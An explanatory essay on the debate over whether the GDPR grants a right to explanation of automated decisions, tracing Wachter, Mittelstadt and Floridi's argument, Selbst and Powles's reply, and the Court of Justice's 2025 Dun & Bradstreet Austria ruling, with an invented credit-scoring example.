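# Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's argument that the GDPR contains no right to explanation

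## The claimed right, the GDPR's text and the kinds of explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. A few of its provisions cover decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, such as automatically refusing an online credit application. Lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed since 2016 over whether these provisions give people a legal right to learn why such a system turned them down.

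Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that the GDPR does not give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. On their reading, it entitles people to "meaningful, but properly limited, information" about how a decision-making system works in general, but not to an account of why the system reached a particular result about them. They called this lesser entitlement a "right to be informed". The three, all then at the Oxford Internet Institute, dated the paper 28 December 2016 and posted it online on 24 January 2017. The journal *International Data Privacy Law* published the final version on 3 June 2017, almost a year before the GDPR began to apply, so no court had yet ruled on the provisions.

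Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, but they regarded its absence as a weakness. They warned that the regulation "runs the risk of being toothless" and proposed legislative steps to make automated decisions more transparent.

### Where the claim came from

The paper was a reply to *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, which two other Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman (2016), presented at a machine-learning workshop in June 2016. They said the new law would create a "right to explanation", which would let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Goodman and Flaxman were writing for engineers, and they welcomed the law because they thought it would push the field towards systems that humans can interpret.

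This first version had a poor legal basis. The passage it presents as the GDPR's Article 11, on automated decisions, is actually Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680 (2016), a sister law of the same date that covers data that police and criminal justice authorities process. That article names only one safeguard, human intervention. For further safeguards, Goodman and Flaxman turned to "the GDPR recitals", the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, and quoted a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" without giving a paragraph number. Those words are in Recital 71 of the GDPR.

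In the 2017 *AI Magazine* version, Goodman and Flaxman reproduced the correct provision, Article 22, and based the right on Articles 13 and 14 instead. They also softened the claim. In the workshop paper, the law creates the right without qualification. In the version that Wachter and colleagues quote, it "will also effectively" create the right, and in the magazine it "may also effectively" do so.

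By then the stronger claim had spread. The news site Fusion covered it on 5 July 2016 and *Wired* on 11 July, according to the press list in Selbst and Powles (2017), *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, the leading statement of the opposite view. Wachter and colleagues say that public bodies repeated it too, including the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Companies had reason to pay attention because the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and, as Goodman and Flaxman pointed out, applies to firms outside Europe that process EU residents' data.

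### What the GDPR provides

In the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it owes the duties at issue here. The GDPR binds controllers directly in every member state, whereas each state had to put its predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, into national law.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR impose notification duties, which require a controller to give the data subject certain information without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from her, and Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere. Article 15, the right of access, lets her ask at any time for her data and for certain information about their use.

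Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same words about automated decisions. The controller must disclose that automated decision-making exists and, "at least" where the decision falls under Article 22, must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for the data subject. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reproduces this wording in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its main ruling on the subject. The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic".

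Article 22 deals with the decisions themselves, in four paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 gives the data subject a right "not to be subject to" a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. "Automated decision" has that narrow sense below.
- Paragraph 2 sets the right aside in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the controller, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down suitable protections.
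- Paragraph 3 covers the contract and consent cases, where the controller must supply the safeguards. These include "at least the right to obtain human intervention", a chance for the data subject to state her view and a chance to contest the decision.
- Paragraph 4 bars decisions under any of the three exceptions from using sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. It allows them only on narrow grounds, one of which is explicit consent, and only with suitable protections.

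Recital 71 covers the same safeguards as Article 22(3), but adds that the data subject should receive specific information and should be able to get "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No other passage in the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. Selbst and Powles observe that its absence from Article 22 accounts for most of the conflict between the two Oxford papers.

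The GDPR's 2016 wording is still the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One of them would lighten the Article 13 duties where the relationship between the parties is clear, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they must negotiate with the European Parliament before the law can change.

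### Recitals and articles

The explanation appears in a recital, which matters a great deal because the articles of an EU regulation lay down rights and duties, while the recitals before them set out the legislators' reasons. The verbs reflect this difference. Under Article 22(3) the controller "shall" provide safeguards, while under Recital 71 those safeguards "should" include an explanation.

The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), which Wachter and colleagues cite, that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a legal rule, but "it cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Recital 71 therefore cannot create a duty that no article provides for, and a person refused credit cannot sue on it alone. But in *Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1997), the same court held that the operative part of a legal act cannot be separated from the reasons for it, and that anyone interpreting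 the operative part must take account of those reasons. In practice, a recital can help a judge choose between two readings of an unclear article.

Most participants in the debate agree that Recital 71 is not binding on its own. Goodman and Flaxman themselves wrote that the preamble "is not itself law", and Selbst and Powles accept that the recital is not enforceable as such, though they give it a clear role in interpretation. Wachter and colleagues cite one dissenter, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who holds that recitals can alter the primary rules. The main disagreement is over whether any wording in the articles is open enough for Recital 71 to inform its interpretation. Possible examples are "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the phrase "at least" in Article 22(3). Wachter and colleagues think the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) are unambiguous, so the recital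 is not needed to interpret them. Edwards and Veale (2018), by contrast, in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash of texts" that different member states might read differently, and doubted that it firmly requires an explanation in any circumstances.

### Two distinctions

"Explanation" can mean several things, and much of the confusion that Wachter and colleagues found in the public debate came from conflating these meanings. They distinguish them in two ways.

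One distinction is between explaining a system and explaining a decision. An explanation of system functionality describes how a decision-making system works in general, including its logic, purpose and likely consequences. It could include a decision tree or a list of the criteria. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as how much weight each feature had in a person's case or which group of people the system compared her with.

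The other is timing. An ex ante explanation comes before the decision and an ex post explanation after it.

Wachter and colleagues hold that one of the four combinations, an ex ante explanation of a specific decision, is logically impossible. A controller can describe its system before or after a decision, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards, because nobody can know the reasons for a decision that has not yet been made. They allow an exception for simple or linear models that the controller defines in advance and discloses in full, since it is possible in principle to predict the reasoning behind a particular result.

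If a duty to inform applies before any decision is made, and only the system's functionality can be explained at that point, then the duty covers only functionality. Wachter and colleagues use this argument to deny that the notification duties require explanations of specific decisions. Recital 71, by contrast, refers to a decision already "reached", so it describes an ex post explanation of a specific decision. The press understood the new right in the same way.

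Goodman and Flaxman had not distinguished these kinds of explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi later separated. They announced a right to an explanation of a decision about a particular user. But they expected an adequate explanation to answer questions about the model as a whole, such as which features play the largest role in prediction, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

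### An invented credit score

Wachter and colleagues illustrate their distinctions with an automated credit-scoring system, but without numbers. The following example is invented, and much simpler than a real scoring model. A lender's computer decides loan applications, with no human involved, by this formula:

Score = 500 + 2 × monthly income in hundreds of euros − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

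The pass mark is 520. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 500 + 40 − 60 + 15 = 495, and the lender refuses her. If she had missed only one payment, she would have scored 525 and got the loan.

| | Before the decision (ex ante) | After the refusal (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **System functionality** | A computer scores applicants on income, missed payments and years at their address. Missed payments lower the score. Too low a score means refusal. | The same general account, with nothing in it about her. |
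| **Specific decision** | Impossible, since there is no decision yet, unless the lender publishes the whole formula. | She scored 495, which is 25 points short. Income added 40 points and her address 15; two missed payments took off 60. |

She learns from the general account that the lender decides by computer and that her payment history counts against her, but not how much it counts or how many missed payments the lender has on file. Wachter and colleagues list the weighting of features under explanations of specific decisions, so under their scheme the lender could leave the 30 points per missed payment out of the general account, even though a formula like this one uses the same figure for every applicant.

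The explanation of the specific decision gives her something to act on. If she has only ever missed one payment, she can see that the lender's record is wrong and that she would pass on the correct facts. If the record is right, she can see that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment, an income of €3,250 or eight years at the same address.

If the lender instead publishes the whole formula, the applicant can work out her score before she applies. Wachter and colleagues allow this exception. But the accuracy of her prediction depends on how well she knows the lender's data. If she believes she missed one payment and the lender has recorded two, she will expect a score of 525, and she won't understand the refusal at 495 until someone tells her which figures went into it. If the lender uses a large neural network, she can't even make the prediction, because no applicant could work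 through the network's calculations by hand.

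## Why the paper finds only a right to be informed

An applicant who wants to know why she scored 495 needs a provision that obliges the lender to tell her. Wachter and colleagues examine three possible legal bases: the safeguards in Article 22(3), the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14, and the right of access in Article 15. They firmly dismiss the first two. They find the right of access harder to dismiss, and rely on how member states had applied the 1995 Directive as well as on the GDPR's wording.

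### The safeguards in Article 22(3)

The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists three safeguards in Article 22(3), and an explanation is not among them. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a controller complies with the law if it provides all three, and that Recital 71 cannot add a fourth.

On the legal status of recitals, Wachter and colleagues cite the Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), whose facts are a close parallel. A German meat company had received public aid for storing beef. The general rules allowed aid only for meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days earlier, though several temporary schemes had extended the limit to ten days. The German version of a later scheme contained a recital saying it was appropriate to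 adapt the time limit, but no article did so. The Court held that the six-day limit applied. In *Case C-162/97*, a later dispute about cattle breeding that Wachter and colleagues do not cite, the Court said more bluntly that a preamble "has no binding legal force".

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because the beef rules contained a definite figure, whereas Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures" and introduces the three safeguards with the words "at least". Wachter and colleagues accept that courts could one day interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation, but they argue that until then controllers have no duty to provide one.

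Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi support this with an argument about fines. A data subject's right normally corresponds to a duty on the controller, who risks a penalty for neglecting it. They argue that fining a company for breaching a duty nobody had clearly stated would conflict with the rule of law and with the right to a fair trial, which is protected by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In their view, courts may interpret the scope of a right, but its legal basis must first be "beyond doubt". This demanding standard is hard to reconcile with their concession that a court could derive the duty from "suitable measures", since the legal basis would be in doubt until the court ruled. The argument gives controllers a good defence against early fines, but it does not settle what Article 22(3) means.

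### How the explanation ended up in a recital

Wachter and colleagues believe that the legislators deliberately left a right to explanation out of Article 22, and the drafts support this view. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend them. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues.

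The Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed adding one to the binding article on profiling, then Article 20. Its amendment would have given people a right to human assessment and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council's text of December 2014 put the explanation in Recital 58, the forerunner of Recital 71, while the article mentioned only human intervention, stating one's view and contesting the decision. The final text of 2016 follows this arrangement. Recital 71 still contains the phrase "after such assessment", although it now refers to human intervention rather than human assessment.

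The legislators are therefore very unlikely to have left out a right to explanation by oversight. They were also willing to add safeguards. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive named only one, the chance to put one's point of view, and the GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

The final text changes one detail of the Council's draft. It introduces the three safeguards with "at least" instead of "such as", which makes them compulsory rather than examples and leaves room for others. The drafting history is still the best evidence that Article 22 contains no express right to an explanation. It is weaker evidence on Article 15, because the institutions were arguing about safeguards, and a legislator who refused to add a new one may have thought that the right of access already covered some of the same ground.

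### Notification duties and the timeline problem

Goodman and Flaxman relied on Articles 13 and 14 to fill the gap in Article 22. Wachter and colleagues reply that the controller must provide the information these articles require when it collects the data, before it has made any decision. They call this the "timeline problem". They cite a 2016 article by Suzanne Rodway, who took the duties to mean that companies must update their privacy notices, for instance to warn that a credit card application might be declined.

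Article 14 fits this account less well because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, a controller that gets the data from a third party has 30 days to notify the data subject. A lender could buy a credit file, refuse the application the same afternoon and send the notice three weeks later, when the reasons for the refusal already exist. Wachter and colleagues mention the ambiguity but do not think it changes the result. In such cases, their reading must depend on the forward-looking wording of the duty, because the notice comes after the decision.

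Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also reject the attempt to combine the notification duties with the safeguards. Articles 13 and 14 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards. Wachter and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that paragraphs 1 and 4 do not deal with safeguards at all, because paragraph 4 requires "suitable measures" for decisions that use sensitive data. But paragraph 4 does not mention an explanation either, so their objection still holds.

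### The right of access

A data subject can use Article 15 after a refusal, so Wachter and colleagues admit that the timeline problem does not apply to it and that a right to the reasons for a specific decision becomes plausible. They still reject that right for several reasons.

Because Articles 13, 14 and 15 share the same wording, Wachter and colleagues read them together. If the wording covers only system functionality in a notice, they argue, it should not mean more when the data subject asks later. The German commentator Boris Paal, whom they cite, also gives Articles 13 and 15 the same scope. Wachter and colleagues add that, under Recital 63, access is meant to let people check that the processing is lawful, and they think reasons for individual decisions go beyond that purpose. This last point is not persuasive, since a person may need to know how a lender used her data before she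 can tell whether the use was lawful.

Wachter and colleagues next consider the phrase "envisaged consequences". A company envisages consequences before they occur. A credit agency, for example, can say in advance that its scores affect the interest rates people pay. If Article 15 were about a decision already made, they argue, the agency would have to predict how that decision would affect the particular person, including how other companies might use it. They say the phrasing would be incoherent on that reading. The duty to disclose the "existence" of automated decision-making likewise requires the controller to say that it uses such methods, not how it reached a result. They conclude that "logic involved", in the same list, must also refer to the system in general.

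Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that the German version of Article 15 supports their reading because it refers to "angestrebten Auswirkungen", which they translate as "intended consequences". A controller can state what it wants a system to achieve without looking at anyone's case. This is weak evidence, since all language versions of an EU law have equal force. In *Casa Fleischhandels*, the Court of Justice gave little weight to a recital in a beef regulation, remarking that it appeared only in the German version.

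In Recital 71, the legislators referred to an explanation of "the decision reached", so they knew how to describe reasons for an individual result. But in Article 15 they referred to the "logic involved" in "such processing". Wachter and colleagues find it odd that the legislators would have used such different words for the same thing.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concede that nobody can be certain of their interpretation "on the basis of semantics alone", because Article 15 sets no deadline for a request. Selbst and Powles start from the same articles but take the opposite view. Wachter and colleagues look for further support in the law that the GDPR replaced.

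### National practice under the 1995 Directive

Article 12(a) of the 1995 Directive already gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data, at least for automated decisions. Member states therefore had two decades to work out what that phrase meant. Drawing on reports that Douwe Korff wrote for the European Commission in 2010, Wachter and colleagues found little case law and no consensus. Most of what they found favoured giving people general information.

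In France, a controller had to disclose the general logic and the types of data it took into account, so that people could challenge a decision, but it did not have to disclose the weight of each feature, at least not in full. British law similarly required controllers to name the factors but not their exact weights, and the Data Protection Act 1998 exempted information about the logic if it was a trade secret. In the invented credit example, neither country's law would have entitled the applicant to the figure of 30 points per missed payment.

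Germany went further in section 6a of its Federal Data Protection Act, under which a person who received an unfavourable automated decision could ask for the main reasons and have the decision explained. The same section separately extended the right of access to the "logical structure" of the processing. Wachter and colleagues reason that if "logic involved" in the Directive had already covered the reasons for decisions, the German legislature would not have needed to create a second right. They also point out that the two provisions use different words.

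The inference is sensible, but the German sources support it less clearly than the argument requires. According to the paper's footnotes, the commentator Kai von Lewinski thought the wording unclear on whether the extended right of access concerned the process or a decision already made, and he regarded that right and the right to reasons as comparable in scope. He also thought that a short statement of the main reason would satisfy the right to reasons. And a national legislature may spell out a right because it wants to remove doubt, not because it thinks the right does not otherwise exist.

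The best-known ruling came from Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 28 January 2014, in case VI ZR 156/13. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg) summarised it in a press release, *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014). A woman's car finance had at first fallen through because the credit agency SCHUFA had given out incorrect information about her. SCHUFA sent her a credit report and an overview of the data behind her score, but she sued for more information and lost. The court held that a credit agency must disclose which personal data it stores and uses in the calculation, but not the comparison groups or the weight of each item, because the German legislature had wanted to protect the agencies' trade secrets, especially the score formula. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) also lists the general values used in the calculation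 as protected.

Under this ruling, the applicant with a score of 495 could find out that her file showed two missed payments, and have it corrected if she had missed only one. A general description of the system would not tell her that much. But if the file was right, she still could not work out what would have got her the loan. The commissioner, Jörg Klingbeil, objected that consumers would not get the transparency they needed, and called on the federal legislature to act.

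The court did not rule on how much of the "logic involved" a controller must disclose, because it found no automated decision in the case. SCHUFA's processing only prepared the evidence, and a human made the decision. The court therefore considered only the general duty to give people information about their data. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the case mainly to show how strongly German courts protected trade secrets. That protection outlasted the Directive, as LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, noted in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that the credit agency before it still withheld its algorithms and weights, even when people asked for them under the GDPR.

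Austrian practice was mixed. The law gave people a right to an understandable account of how the automated decision-making proceeded, and in most decisions the authorities required only an explanation of how the system worked. But in December 2007 the Austrian Data Protection Commission said that the right also covered the criteria and their weighting, so that a person could understand how the controller had reached its decision. Trade secrets could limit the disclosure, to an extent the Commission wanted to decide case by case. Its remarks were hypothetical, because the applicant had made an ordinary access request, not one under the special provision on automated decisions. They still show that a data protection authority could read "logic" to include reasons for a specific decision.

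Wachter and colleagues predict from this history that the right of access will stay limited to system functionality if courts treat the GDPR as member states treated the Directive. If anything, they expect the GDPR's right to be narrower, because the Directive's right did not refer to future consequences. National practice is reasonable evidence of what lawyers understood by "logic involved", but it does not bind the Court of Justice, and much of it rested on national statutes that the GDPR was about to displace.

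### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are much of the reason the right of access has been limited in national practice, and Wachter and colleagues expect them to have the same effect under the GDPR. Recital 63 says that the right should not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property, in particular the copyright in software, but that these interests should not lead a controller to refuse all information. The Directive had a similar rule.

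Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi think the balance between disclosure and trade secrets will usually favour a limited account of how the system works, without the weights or the reasons for a particular result. Early German commentators on the GDPR took a similar view. Paal thought "meaningful information" required basic information about an algorithm's logic but not the algorithm itself. Commentators also worried that people who knew the details could manipulate the system. One of them, Florian Schmidt-Wudy, allowed for some information about the algorithm where a person needed it to check the accuracy of the processing, provided trade secrets were protected.

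Unlike the arguments about wording, the argument from trade secrets is about limits on how much a controller must disclose, but it does not show that Article 15 concerns only the system in general. Protecting trade secrets would also restrict any right to explanation that courts or legislators might create later. To address this, Wachter and colleagues propose letting a trusted third party examine automated systems, including their individual decisions, without making the companies' secrets public.

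### The right to be informed and the routes to more

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi conclude that the GDPR grants only a "right to be informed" about the system in general, subject to the controller's competing interests. They recommend this term so that people do not confuse the entitlement with a right to reasons. They do not present it as much of an advance, because the Directive had offered a comparable right since 1995 and, in their judgment, that right had not been effective in providing transparency. The GDPR even seemed to them to offer less than some existing national laws, such as Germany's, which gave people a right to reasons.

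They did not think that the matter was closed. They describe four ways in which a right to an explanation of specific decisions could still arise:

1. A member state passes its own law requiring explanations, as Germany had done under the Directive.
2. Controllers volunteer explanations as an extra safeguard, perhaps because people need them in order to use the safeguards in Article 22(3).
3. Courts interpret Article 22(3) broadly and hold that its safeguards require an explanation.
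4. Courts hold that the information due under Article 15, including the "logic involved", covers the reasons for a specific decision.

Wachter and colleagues consider two of the four routes to a right to explanation the most plausible, both of which depend on court rulings. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which the GDPR established, could support either one.

Wachter and colleagues make a good case for deriving a right to explanation from Article 22(3). The right to contest a decision means little to someone who cannot find out how the controller reached it. Under British law implementing the Directive, for example, a person could demand a new decision but had no way to assess the reliability of the old one. They add that without an explanation people would struggle to exercise their rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They cite Article 6 of the Convention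 and Article 47 of the Charter both for the controller that faces a fine under an unclear law and for the person who cannot challenge a decision in court.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi are inconsistent about how plausible the Article 15 route to a right to explanation is. They conclude from the Austrian decision that "logic involved" is broad enough to include some of the reasons for a specific decision. They rank this route among the two most plausible, but then call it "plausible (but unlikely)" and, in their recommendations, call the same reading of Article 15 "implausible". The first two statements are compatible, since an unlikely route can still be likelier than the alternatives, but the third contradicts them. They also don't explain why national legislation should be less plausible than a ruling they consider unlikely, when Germany had already legislated and they thought further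 national laws on automated decisions "highly likely". They recommended that legislators add a right to explanation to Article 22(3) if they wanted one, and state in Article 15 whether people may learn the reasons for a specific decision or only how the system works.

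## The opposing reading and the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling

Selbst and Powles published the most direct reply to Wachter and colleagues in the same journal later in 2017. They hold that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They find this right in Articles 13 to 15 and accept that it could not be derived from Article 22 alone.

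### What makes information meaningful

Selbst and Powles start from the word "meaningful". The 1995 Directive gave a right only to "knowledge of the logic involved", so they argue that the legislators must have added the word for a reason. Articles 13 to 15 give rights to the data subject, so the information has to be meaningful to that person, who probably has no technical training.

Selbst and Powles then argue, more tentatively, that the information should be judged by what it allows the data subject to do. At a minimum, she should learn enough to use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, including the right to contest the decision. Someone refused a loan, for example, should understand the refusal well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles would leave the form of the explanation open. A rule that controllers must always name the principal factors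 might prevent the use of neural networks even where engineers could explain them usefully in another way.

They acknowledge that explanations also matter for a person's sense of autonomy, but they don't want to base the right on that. People differ in how much explanation they need to feel in control, and such a vague interest would fare badly against a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets.

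Selbst and Powles do not say exactly how far the right extends. They see two ways to read the words "envisaged consequences" and do not choose between them. The phrase may be a separate item, covering effects such as the interest rate on a loan, or it may qualify "logic", so that the controller must explain how the system treats this particular person. Their case for individual reasons therefore depends more on the purpose of the information than on any express wording.

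### Their objections to the paper

Selbst and Powles object first to the paper's title, which denies any right to explanation even though Wachter and colleagues describe their own "right to be informed" as a limited right to an explanation of system functionality. Selbst and Powles feared that the first company to face a claim would cite the title to avoid giving any meaningful information. Their criticism of the title is fair, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of specific decisions.

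They dispute that claim by questioning the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained machine-learning model is generally deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone with a complete account of the system and a person's data can therefore work out the decision about that person.

In the invented credit score example, this argument works if the lender publishes its formula, because the applicant can then calculate her 495 herself. She can't do that from a list of the three factors, however consistent the computer is. Selbst and Powles agree that the GDPR does not require a complete account of the system, so determinism alone does not prove their case. They also need to show that a list of factors without weights is not "meaningful". They think such a list might help a person spot some errors, but it is "not much of an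 explanation".

Selbst and Powles go too far when they suggest that, because one model decides every case, the way it weighs features is never specific to one case. That is true of the invented formula, but another lender's model might ignore missed payments for applicants earning over €5,000 a month and refuse everyone else who has missed one. The same rules would apply to everyone, but a missed payment would be the reason for one person's refusal and irrelevant to another's. Selbst and Powles themselves observe that a typical person learns a good deal from the average importance of each feature, while an outlier learns nothing from it.

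They also reject the argument that an Article 13 notice comes too early to explain a specific decision. In their view, a controller that has the data can run the model before it issues a decision and explain the result in the notice. This only works if the controller already has all the inputs. A lender that takes an application and then orders a credit file does not yet know about any missed payments when the notice is due.

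Selbst and Powles's objection on Article 15 is more convincing. Wachter and colleagues extended to Article 15 a conclusion that rested on timing, though they admit that the timing problem does not arise there. Selbst and Powles call this bootstrapping. Wachter and colleagues still have their arguments from the phrase "envisaged consequences" and from the contrast with Recital 71, which do not depend on timing.

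Selbst and Powles consider the drafting history inconclusive because the negotiators rejected many proposals, and their failure to agree on an addition to the Directive's text is poor evidence of what the rest of the text means. They also suggest that Articles 12 to 15 may already have covered the explanation. They add that Wachter and colleagues dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding while relying on other recitals to protect trade secrets.

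### The authorities' guidelines and a third position

The EU's data protection authorities initially gave Wachter and colleagues some support. In October 2017 their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, published a draft of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. As Selbst and Powles acknowledge, the draft took Article 15 to imply "a more general form of oversight", not a right to learn the reasons for an individual result.

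The Working Party reworded this in the final version of February 2018 but kept the contrast. Under Article 15, the controller should describe the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and give general information, notably the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". The invented applicant could probably expect to hear that missed payments count heavily, but not that hers had lowered her score by 60 points. But elsewhere in the guidelines, the Working Party calls for enough information for the person to understand the reasons for the decision, and warns that she can contest it only if she fully understands its basis. Each side could therefore quote the guidelines, which did not bind the courts.

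Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), took a third position, that a right to explanation would be a weak remedy even if it existed. It would apply only to some decisions, and the explanations that computer scientists can produce may not be the ones that people need. It would also leave each person to bring their own case, although algorithms often do harm through the way they classify whole groups. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that does not help them. They put more hope in impact assessments, certification and outside bodies that could examine whole systems.

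### A €10 phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The court found that D&B had breached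 Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding further information.

The decision became final, but CK gained nothing from it. D&B supplied no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court in Vienna. To find out what D&B actually had to do, that court appointed an expert, who said that it must disclose at least:

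- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that if she could not verify what D&B told her, any controller could answer an access request with false information.

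The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court of Justice suspended the case until its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which decided whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It ruled on CK's case on 27 February 2025.

### The right the Court found in Article 15

The Court held that a data subject may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in automatically using her personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The controller must provide the relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

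The Court began with the wording of "logic involved", which it found broad enough to cover many kinds of logic. It noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". Wachter and colleagues had used the German wording for "envisaged consequences" to argue for a narrower duty. The Court treated those consequences as part of the context but did not use them to limit the "logic".

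The Court then turned to the purpose of the provision. A person subject to an automated decision has a right to this information mainly so that she can state her view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). She cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had proposed much the same test in 2017. Wachter and colleagues had also recognised the strength of this argument, but they expected courts to use it to add a safeguard to Article 22(3), whereas the Court used it to interpret Article 15.

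The Court drew support for this step from Recital 71. It inferred that a person subject to an automated decision "must" have a right to an explanation of it, although the recital says "should". It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives that person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result of the decision. The right therefore comes from the article, and the recital helps to interpret it, which is consistent with the earlier case law on recitals.

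### What the controller must explain

The controller must describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. A controller cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. But it does not comply merely by giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

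The Court of Justice of the European Union did not go through the expert's list item by item, and it did not say whether D&B must tell CK the value it gave her for each factor, or the intervals. CK can obtain her data under the opening words of Article 15(1), and D&B need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The Court said that D&B must explain how it arrived at the "actual" assessment, if that differed from the score it had sent her. A general account of how D&B scores people would not explain this. The Court left the Vienna court to apply these principles and decide what CK should receive.

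The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, had proposed a fuller explanation that would cover the criteria and their weighting and let the person verify that the method led to the result. Commenting on his Opinion before the judgment, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) doubted that an explanation could be both simple enough for anyone to follow and complete enough to verify. The Court kept the requirement of simplicity and did not adopt the verification test. CK can check whether D&B holds the right data about her, but she may have to rely on an authority or court to establish whether its explanation is true.

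### Explaining by different data

The Court suggested explaining CK's profile by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court could find this sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but the ruling does not require such an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, overstates the ruling by treating it as a requirement in every case that the person can understand how far different data would have changed the result.

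Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed it with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018. Under their proposal, controllers would tell people the smallest change that would have produced the result those people wanted, without explaining the system's internal logic. The Swiss commentary in CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* links the Court's suggestion to this work and describes the method as a good one. The judgment does not cite the three researchers, but Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR requires an explanation of a specific decision, had helped design a kind that the Court was willing to accept.

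In the invented example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, which would help her contest a mistaken record. But it could also truthfully tell her only that she would have got it with an income of €3,250, which would not help her find the mistake. A counterfactual does not by itself reveal all the data the lender used, so she also needs the other information the Court requires.

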